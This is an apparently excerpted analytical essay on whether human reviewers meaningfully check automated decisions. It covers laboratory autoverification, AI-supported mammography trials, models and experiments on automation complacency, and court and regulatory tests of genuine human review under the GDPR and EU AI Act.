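A person reviews a result if it differs from the patient's last one by more than 1.96 × √2 × √(A² + W²), where A is the instrument's usual variation and W is the natural variation within one person, both in percent. The √2 accounts for variation in both the old and new results. If A is 3% and W is 4%, the limit is about 14%. About 5% of patients whose health hasn't changed will exceed the limit by chance, so many of the results that reach a person are fine.

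At the University of Iowa's hospital, the share of test results released by software rose from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years, so staff went from checking 600 of every 1,000 results to checking five, Krasowski, Davis and colleagues (2014) report in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*. The software's rules also caught some very rare mistakes, such as results showing more albumin than total protein. Such results are impossible because albumin is a protein, and they usually meant the sample was too small or contained an air bubble.

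Recent figures from other hospitals are lower. In Çinpolat's laboratory, the software released 71% of results, but it released every result for only 21% of tubes, so someone still had to review results from about four tubes in five. That may be why the typical routine result arrived only 12 minutes sooner.

The share of results released without review depends partly on the limits a laboratory chooses. When Ünlü Gül and colleagues used the manufacturer's normal range for transferrin, a protein that carries iron, their rules passed 23% of results. When they held back only results that fell within the highest or lowest 2% of past values, the rules passed 89%, though the test was no more accurate.

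### Whether people had stopped checking

Laboratory specialists often say that manual approval had become a chore. Titus (2022), in the trade magazine CAP Today, quotes Darci Block of the Mayo Clinic, who said that its "mundane nature" led to fatigue and possible errors. Mayo's central laboratory produces about one result per second around the clock. If staff spent five seconds on each, five people would have to be approving results at all times. Careful approval of every result is therefore implausible, but these figures don't measure how many errors people were missing.

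There is better evidence that approval was inconsistent. Ünlü Gül and colleagues had seven members of staff review the same 328 patient reports. The strictest held back 95 and the most lenient 33. The software's rules held back 73 reports, of which individual reviewers would have released between 23 and 48. Nobody established which reports contained errors, so the strictest reviewer may have been the most accurate or just the most cautious. But whether a doubtful report was released clearly depended on who reviewed it.

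Researchers have also used seeded errors. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC), Analytical and Preanalytical Error*, a review of research on laboratory errors, describes a study that simulated mix-ups by altering half of a set of diabetes results. Given one altered and one genuine result, the best expert would have rated the altered one more suspicious about 73% of the time, compared with 79% for a program. In a second study, the program beat seven of 11 experts.

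Real mix-ups are much rarer. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* puts them at about one sample in 1,000, probably an underestimate, and says they often go unnoticed because staff have so many samples to check. Rare errors are hard for software too. If a program caught 80% of mix-ups and wrongly flagged 1% of good samples, then among 100,000 samples with 100 mix-ups, it would catch 80 and raise 999 false alarms.

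Software does not always do better than people. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) cites a study in which trained staff were better than the language model GPT-4 at recognising samples contaminated with drip fluid. A more specialised program later found contaminated samples that routine practice had missed.

So manual approval was inconsistent and probably poor at catching swapped samples, but these studies don't show that it had become a formality. To show this, a laboratory would have had to record how many errors its staff caught in ordinary work before the software took over.

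### Testing the rules against the people they replace

*National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) gives laboratories a two-phase test for new rules. Staff first enter made-up results just above, just below and exactly at each limit to check whether the software follows the rules. They then compare the software's decisions on real results with decisions made by hand. If the software would release a result that a person would hold, the team has to examine the case and may change the rule.

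Çinpolat's laboratory spent about six months on this test and evaluated roughly 1.3 million results. But when the standard is a person's decision, even a test that large measures only agreement with that person, and the seven Turkish reviewers show how much the result depends on who that person is. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, criticize comparing software with people for the same reason.

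Çinpolat's laboratory partly avoided this problem by preparing samples with known faults, such as an added interfering substance, so the right answer didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The laboratory used these seeded errors to test the software rather than its staff.

Passing such a test once isn't enough. Mayo installed a new instrument that sent a different message when a sample contained burst red cells. Nobody had updated the software to recognise the message, so it released results for three kinds of test that it should have held. According to Titus, "a very savvy tech" eventually noticed. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, requires them to test automatic release at the start and again after any change that could affect its logic. Mayo had done some testing, but too little with real samples, during a period of staff turnover and the pandemic. The tech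 who caught the mistake wasn't responsible for approving those results, and a laboratory where people see only five results in 1,000 has fewer chances to notice a mistake by luck.

### Replacing the second reader in breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists separately read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and they or their colleagues settle any disagreement. This *double reading* takes twice the work, although the vast majority of scans show no cancer (Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*).

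The second reader was still improving detection. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* is a retrospective study of 257,671 Danish mammograms taken between 2014 and 2018. The first reader alone found 63.7% of the cancers diagnosed within two years, while double reading found 73.9%. First readers may have been less careful because they knew a colleague would also look, but a gap of ten percentage points is hard to explain if second readers were simply approving the first reader's decisions.

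The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, about 90% of the total, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

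Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarizes.

| Outcome | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
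|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, because the data are compatible with a range from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

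The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also came more from finding extra cancers than from missing fewer. If the AI group had had 1.76 cancers per 1,000 between screenings, like the other group, its share would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Others could have become dangerous after the two-year follow-up, and later screening rounds should help show how many.

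Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to interim results from 2023 cited in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The design would predict a drop of about this size. If 90% of scans get one reading and 10% get two, the average is 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, or 45% fewer.

### Where programmes have changed

Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions have started introducing AI-supported screening, but doesn't name them. Denmark's programme also uses AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review, reports that the work of reading scans there fell by 33.5% while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans. Those figures don't come from a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed.

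Germany has introduced AI into routine mammography screening but has kept the second radiologist. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the programme requires two independent readers.

England is still testing whether software can replace the second reader of mammograms, in a trial at 30 sites (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). The £10 million trial was launched in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that AI would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

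In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, AI with one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone did about as well as two. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian proposal in which AI would read every scan first and radiologists would read only those it rated high-risk. Using past scans, its developers estimated that this would cut radiologists' reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

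### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

European rules already allow one program to report some scans without a radiologist. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. Fischer (2022), in *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*, reported that the approval covered 32 European countries. The consultancy Hardian Health, in its assessment *Autonomous Radiology AI*, confirmed the approval but preferred the term "partial autonomy".

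Oxipit says ChestLink could handle 15% to 40% of a hospital's daily chest X-ray reports. The company first runs the program on the hospital's old X-rays and reports, sometimes covering a couple of years, to estimate how many normal scans it can identify with high certainty. Researchers in Britain compared the program with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays, about 45% of which the clinicians had considered normal, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Like the laboratory comparisons, these tests measure agreement with people, who may have missed the same things as the program. Approval doesn't show how many hospitals let the program report without a radiologist.

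### Why hospitals could measure first

Errors are easier to measure in breast screening than in decisions like bail and lending, because a missed cancer usually becomes known. If a woman is diagnosed a year after a clear mammogram, researchers can check how each reader and the software judged the scan. Hospitals also keep old scans, so they can test a program on hundreds of thousands of them without affecting anyone's care.

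Outside bodies called for testing. Besides the American accreditation rule and the Croatian recommendations, the international guideline *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (Marquardt, Stang and colleagues, 2019) covers how laboratories should design and test automatic release. Medical software needs a regulator's approval, and European guidelines recommend double reading, so a screening programme needs a good argument for dropping it.

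Responsibility also stayed with the hospital. Under the Croatian recommendations, the laboratory's manager approves the rules, and at Mayo the medical director signs off on the rules' test results. Neither has to claim that they looked at each patient's result. Cigna's medical directors put their names on individual denials, which made it look as if a doctor had considered each one. A laboratory that openly releases results by rule doesn't need such signatures, and if a result is wrong, it can't easily blame a technologist who never saw it.

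Reliability wasn't the only reason for these changes. Laboratories were short of staff and wanted faster results, and radiologists are scarce in much of Europe. Hospitals learned from measurement whether they could do without some of the reviewers, but they looked into it in large part because of the shortages.

### The reader who remains

In MASAI, nine in ten scans were read by only one radiologist, and we don't know how carefully those radiologists look. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used Norwegian mammograms to test the software version used in MASAI. The software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about 13% were among the scans that would have had a single reader under MASAI's rules. If MASAI's Swedish scans were similar, radiologists found about one cancer in every 18 scans with the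 top score, but only one in every 1,100 of the others.

A radiologist who knows that the software has given a scan a low score has good reason to expect no cancer, and experiments have shown that AI can mislead doctors. MASAI's good overall result doesn't show that the single readers caught the cancers in low-scoring scans. Even if they had missed every one, the AI group would still have found roughly 5.6 cancers per 1,000 women, more than the 5.0 that ordinary double reading found. The trial also recruited for only 20 months, and a radiologist who has read low-scoring scans for ten years may look at them differently.

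The newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the Norwegian cancers, which would leave the single reader with fewer to catch but also mean seeing them less often. A screening programme could test its readers by mixing in old mammograms that showed a cancer but got a low score. The women would already have been diagnosed, so a planted scan, unlike a planted denial of benefits, would put no one at risk as long as the programme kept it out of patients' records.

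## How a machine's reliability changes the reviewer's attention

A person reviewing an improving machine is in much the same position as the radiologist who reads low-scoring scans alone. As the machine becomes more reliable, it makes fewer errors, but the reviewer may also catch a smaller share of them. Whether fewer errors get through depends on whether the drop in errors outweighs the drop in the reviewer's attention.

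### A simple model of effort

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A reviewer chooses how much effort, e, to put into each case, from 0 to 1, and e is also her chance of catching an error. The machine errs at rate p. Each error she misses causes a loss L, and she bears a share s of it, perhaps as blame or a smaller bonus. Effort costs her ke²/2, so each further bit of care costs more than the last. Her expected cost per case is

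p(1 − e)sL + ke²/2

A slight increase in her effort reduces her expected loss by psL per unit of effort and adds ke per unit to her burden. Her best effort level is e = psL/k, where the two are equal, or e = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. She then misses errors in a fraction p(1 − e) of all cases.

Suppose sL/k is 10. If the machine gets 10% of cases wrong, the reviewer makes full effort and misses nothing. If it gets 5% wrong, her effort is 0.5 and she misses half of the errors, so missed errors make up 2.5% of all cases. If it gets 1% wrong, her effort is 0.1 and missed errors make up 0.9% of all cases. Reducing the machine's error rate from 10% to 5% therefore raises the number of missed errors from 0 to 25 per 1,000 cases.

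| Machine's error rate | Missed errors in the basic model | With time for an effort of only 0.2 | With a penalty for disagreeing | With no stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 8% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4% | 3.75% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1% |

With a tight time limit, a better machine always helps, because the reviewer has little attention left to withdraw. If she instead faces a penalty d whenever she overrides the machine, catching an error is worth only sL − d to her, and her effort falls to p(sL − d)/k. The table assumes that d is half of sL. If d is as large as sL, she makes no effort and gains nothing by reporting an error she happens to notice. The naviHealth case managers who risked dismissal for missing their target may have been in that position.

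A reviewer who bears none of the loss (s = 0) makes no effort however reliable the machine is, so the machine's error rate does not explain her inattention.

Missing more errors can be worthwhile if it saves the reviewer enough effort. Let k be 1, and compare a reviewer who bears all of a loss of 10 with one who bears a tenth of a loss of 100. Both have an sL/k of 10, so they behave identically. When the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the total loss per case, counting both missed errors and effort, falls from 0.5 to about 0.4 for the first reviewer but rises from 0.5 to about 2.6 for the second. In this model, a more reliable machine can increase the total loss only when other people bear part of the loss from errors, as they do when a clerk reviews someone else's benefits.

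### Why a firm might want a worse machine

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar result from the employer's side. In their model, an employee looks for the best of several projects and learns what they are worth with a probability equal to the employee's effort. An AI learns this with probability E, at no cost. If the employee makes the final decision but has learned nothing, they accept the AI's suggestion. The employee therefore loses less by not looking when the AI is better, so effort falls as E rises. Giving the AI the final decision usually reduces effort further, because the employee's work then affects the choice only when the AI has found nothing.

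Suppose the firm earns 100 from its favourite project and 80 from the employee's, while the employee gains equally from both. In the simplest version of the model, the employee makes full effort without an AI, and the firm earns 80. With an AI that succeeds 40% of the time, the employee's effort drops to 60%, and the firm earns 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 64. The firm gets back to 80 only when the AI succeeds 80% of the time, or 75% if the AI has the final say.

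A firm that cannot reach that level might prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best it could build. It might even choose what Athey and colleagues call an "antagonistic AI", one biased towards projects the employee dislikes, so that the employee works to avoid them. If a perfect AI were available, the firm would use it.

In the basic version of their model, the AI either gives the right answer or makes no suggestion. That makes the employee's job easier than a reviewer's, because a claims doctor or bail judge may face a wrong recommendation that looks like a right one. The model is also purely theoretical, so experiments are needed to show whether people really relax this much.

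### Steady machines and rare errors

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an early experiment in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected was constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system had become substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one.

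The effort model doesn't predict this, because its predictions depend on how often a machine fails, not on how steady its failure rate is. People may stop checking a machine once they think they know how it behaves, even if they know it isn't very good.

When the participants' only task was to watch for malfunctions, they noticed failures very efficiently however reliable the system was. This fits the model, because someone with nothing else to do gives up little by watching closely. If k fell to a tenth of its earlier value, the reviewer in the illustration would make full effort at any error rate of 1% or more. So the same machine could get a proper review from someone with one job and a nominal one from someone who has to fit it in among other work.

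Psychologists have also studied people looking for things that are rarely there, such as weapons in luggage. In a well-known experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In 1,000 images, that comes to 35 missed targets when half contain one and three when 1% do, because the number of targets fell much more than attention did. If reviewers miss a machine's errors in the same way, improving the machine still leaves fewer missed errors, as in the model's step from 5% to 1%. For the total to rise, as it does in the model's step from 10% to 5%, attention would have to fall much more sharply than it did in this experiment.

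Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before calling something a target and may also give up searching sooner. They mostly keep their ability to tell targets from harmless objects. In studies of road hazards and abnormal blood cells, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they got feedback on their answers, probably because the feedback taught them how rare the targets were. Telling a reviewer after every file that the machine was right again could therefore weaken the review.

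Reviewers sometimes stop paying attention without deciding to save effort, and this can happen even to a reviewer who would be blamed for every mistake. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed misses of the rarer targets mainly to mind wandering.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

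In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes its user less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. He told those with an AI how accurate it was and let them practise with it. He paid recruiters a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions. The results below cover each recruiter's last 32 applications and adjust for differences between the groups.

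| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which is good evidence that reliability affects how long people look. But they did not open significantly more of the applicant's information. They made correct decisions one percentage point more often, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They also scored higher on a ten-point scale that accounted for both correctness and confidence, but that difference was only borderline significant.

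The share of recommendations that recruiters followed allows a rough estimate of how many AI mistakes they caught. If the published averages are right, recruiters with the 85% accurate AI overrode about half of its mistakes and a fifth of its correct recommendations. Those with the 75% accurate AI overrode about 95% of its mistakes and nearly a third of its correct recommendations. They would have caught far more mistakes, but rejecting more good advice would have cancelled out the gain. But 95% is hard to believe for recruiters who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so one of the averages may be misleading.

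The blogger Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% accurate AI would have done better alone than with a recruiter, whose involvement lowered accuracy to 74%. He concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. He also doubts that the difference between the two imperfect AIs would replicate. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions said the 75% AI made "some mistakes" and the 85% AI made "a few", so either the wording or the number could have affected the recruiters.

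Collins's point is a strong objection to deliberately using a worse machine. A firm that did so with Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have gained at most one percentage point over giving them the better AI, and lost about ten percentage points compared with letting the better AI decide. Using a worse machine makes sense only if people are good at the task when they try. Dell'Acqua's mathematical model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, but his recruiters fell far short of that.

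### Physicians and an AI that stopped working

The recruiters knew how good their AI was, but a reviewer in an office may not notice that a reliable machine has become less accurate. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarizes a randomised trial of this situation, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%.

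The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly.

In the last stage the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer was an override, and the physicians still overrode it at least 58% of the time. They often disagreed with it on single cases without concluding that it was broken. An organization that relies on its reviewers to report a failing machine could therefore miss the failure even while they correct many of its errors. A manager watching the override rate would have had a better chance of noticing the change than most of the physicians did.

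When the AI was right 90% of the time, the physicians using it were right 81% of the time. Like the recruiters, they did worse than the AI alone when it was working well.

### When reviewers resist

People can also be too reluctant to follow a machine. Dell'Acqua told one group that their AI was right more than 99% of the time, and they still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, nearly always wrongly. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

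*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarizes earlier research on this *algorithm aversion*. People tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they have evidence that it does better than a person. They follow it more readily if they have some control over its output, and will knowingly give up accuracy to get that control. Studies of aversion have mostly asked people to predict what others will do, such as how students will perform or whether a defendant will be rearrested. Studies of automation bias have mostly used questions that could be answered at the time, such as whether an aircraft has a fault. This difference may help explain why bail judges and loan officers disagree with algorithms so freely, though the Spanish and Polish officials also made predictions and rarely disagreed.

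De-Arteaga and colleagues then studied what happened when a real program went wrong. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-abuse hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family, to use when deciding which calls the county should investigate. The program marked the most serious cases as "mandatory", but staff could still decline to investigate them with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault made the program read some of a family's records as zero, so some scores were wrong.

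Staff chose to investigate 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those the program had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct records would have produced a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. Later decisions suggest that staff were also good at recognizing real need. When social workers investigated the underestimated cases in this range, they opened a case for more than half of the families, compared with 15% for the rest.

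Staff could resist the faulty scores more easily because they heard the call and could look up the family's records, including the ones the program had misread. It also helped that they had learned the job before the county introduced the program. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who had never worked without a score, would do as well.

The comparison isn't an experiment, and many of the scores were wrong by only a point or two. The mistaken flags may still have influenced staff, since staff investigated 57% of those cases but only about 45% of cases overall. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that reviewers under real conditions can catch a machine's errors. In terms of the effort model, checking took little effort because the staff already had much of the information they needed. Participants in the drone experiment described earlier could not look at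 the evidence again and mostly deferred to the machine.

### How well the remedies work

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that earlier researchers tried making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Neither method stopped people missing rare targets. An employer who sets a minimum review time may therefore get longer reviews that catch few extra errors.

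#### Seeded errors

Seeded errors can improve a review as well as test it. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L-like shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers mixed in displays that they knew contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and still rarely reported one that wasn't there.

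The researchers added 50 displays with planted targets to 250 ordinary displays, only 25 of which contained a target. This raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Further experiments suggested that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback itself. An office with few real errors might have to plant many to get a similar effect.

Planting targets also mainly helped students find targets like the planted ones. When students looked for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter did little to help them find the other. An insurer that planted only wrong diagnosis codes might make its reviewers better at spotting wrong codes but no better at noticing a patient's unusual history.

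Seeding can work as a routine, as it does in airports. In many countries, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener immediately afterwards. Under the American rules that Becker and colleagues describe, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. But in breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

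#### Judging first

Another proposal is to have reviewers form an opinion before they see the machine's. In the heart-sound trial, one group of physicians did this and performed no better overall. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. But an MIT-linked study of diagnosis, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, suggested that committing to a view first may reduce overreliance, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. For now, recording first judgements is easier to justify as a way to measure how much reviewers defer to the machine than as a way to make them defer less.

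#### Fewer but harder cases

If rare errors make people careless, an organization could send its reviewers only the doubtful cases. In the effort model with sL/k at 10, if a machine makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who sees them all makes an effort of 0.3 and catches nine errors. If software can pick out 100 doubtful cases that contain 24 of the errors, the reviewer makes full effort and catches all 24, while the other six get through unseen. If the software picks 100 cases at random, they contain about three errors, and the reviewer catches about one.

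So the remedy depends on how well the machine can predict its own errors. The evidence for the remedy is indirect. People in the flight simulator watched well when they had only one task, and the 1,053 testers who mostly approved a dangerous command had seen it among many harmless ones. But people in Yan's study who wrote rules to reduce their prompts approved a larger share of the bad actions they still saw.

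#### Rewards for catches

Rewards can help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that they reduced people's tendency to miss rare targets. But Dell'Acqua paid all his recruiters for accuracy, and those with the 85% AI spent no more time than those with no AI. In the effort model, the reward has to grow as errors become rarer. A reviewer with no other stake makes an effort of pr/k, where r is the reward for each error she catches. With k at 1, keeping her effort at 0.5 requires a reward of 10 when the machine errs in 5% of cases and 50 when it errs in 1%. The employer pays the same total either way, because the reviewer catches a fifth as many errors at the lower error rate.

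Rewards can also encourage people to report errors that aren't there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tested in an early set of experiments on rare targets, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also led to more false alarms. Researchers have also falsely told people that they had missed targets. This made them find more of the real ones, but in a mammography task it made them too ready to report cancer. An employer who pays for catches therefore has to check each one and penalize false alarms. That is easiest with planted errors, because the employer already knows the right answer.

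## How courts and regulators test whether review is real

An employer has little reason to pay for seeded errors or bonuses if a signature is enough to satisfy the law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seemed to encourage such signatures, because Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

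A bank that lets software refuse loans falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. It may do this only if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. The bank must also explain the logic involved, and it usually has to let applicants contest the decision and have a person review it. If an employee approves each refusal, the decision is arguably no longer "solely" automated, and Article 22 doesn't apply. Paying that employee may cost less than complying, so the bank may have a reason to keep the position even if the employee never disagrees with the software.

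In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, European regulators warn companies against "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it doesn't count as a reviewer. This comes close to defining nominal review, but the guidelines don't explain how it would be detected by an outsider, such as an applicant who sees only a letter and not the company's records.

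### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

An administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The court reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a general prohibition,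 so people are protected without having to invoke it.

The only evidence about the lenders' behaviour was the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, which means the override rate for low scores is close to zero. The EU court did not set a threshold for when a lender draws strongly on a score. In the American bank supervisor's sample table described earlier, staff lent to about one in eight applicants who scored below 650, and it's unclear whether a lender like that would meet the test.

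As in Dane County, frequent agreement with a score doesn't necessarily mean deference to it, but this may not matter under SCHUFA. The court wanted somebody to be able to explain the refusal, and a lender that relies on an outside score can't, however carefully its officer reads the file. The reasoning is less compelling for a bank that builds its own score, because the bank can explain how the score was produced.

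Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling two weeks later to a program that estimated unemployed people's chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, much as Poland's program did. A lower court had cleared the program because advisers at the job centres made the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back because the advisers' formal power to decide did not show how much they relied on the program's result.

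A phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that people in her position can demand an intelligible explanation of how the check used their data, and that giving them a complicated formula isn't enough. If a company claims the details are trade secrets, a regulator or court must see them and weigh the interests on both sides.

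### Uber: what the reviewers could show

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the reviewers themselves. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal, accusing them of fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour. It said that employees of a specialist risk team in Kraków then investigated, and that at least two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A district court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

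In April 2023 the appeal court found that the human part in Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts was "not much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees involved had. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts, and the drivers received standard messages that gave little idea of what they had supposedly done. The court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions. That October a district court found that Uber had not fully complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

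The two Dutch courts differed mainly over what Uber had to prove. The district court accepted a description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the employees had influenced the result. Uber's two-person rule resembles double reading of mammograms, but the second person adds nothing if both accept the software's flag. Records showing that the team had spent half an hour on each flagged driver and cleared, say, 30% of them would have been far more persuasive than an organization chart.

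Like the California judge who let part of the suit against Cigna proceed, the Dutch judges could reject Uber's reliance on human involvement without knowing how often the software was wrong. They had no figure like the 1.2 seconds in the Cigna suit, and their ruling doesn't establish how long the employees spent on a case. But because they made Uber prove that the review was real, missing records counted against the company instead of against the drivers, who could never have obtained them. The ruling doesn't show that the drivers were innocent or that the software was unreliable.

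### The AI Act and the reviewer's awareness

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person really makes. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of AI systems on the market. These include systems used for credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about public benefits, but the Act doesn't cover military systems. Companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that the overseer can understand the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

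The builder must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is apparently the first time EU law has named a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch because the duty falls on the builder, but automation bias also depends on motivation, workload and management, which the builder doesn't control. UnitedHealth's case managers, for example, could have seen warnings about automation bias on their screens and still faced discipline for departing from the predicted length of stay.

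Awareness may not help much. The Israeli officers who approved Lavender's targets reportedly knew that one in ten was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the bias instead of just requiring people to know about it, but they point out that bias is hard to prove because someone has to know what the unbiased decision would have been. Seeded errors would partly solve this problem. Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

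These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, also gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies to comply, and complains that nobody has explained how to comply or who the overseer should be.

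### Britain's guidance

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The new law lets organizations make most such decisions as long as they tell people, let them respond and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

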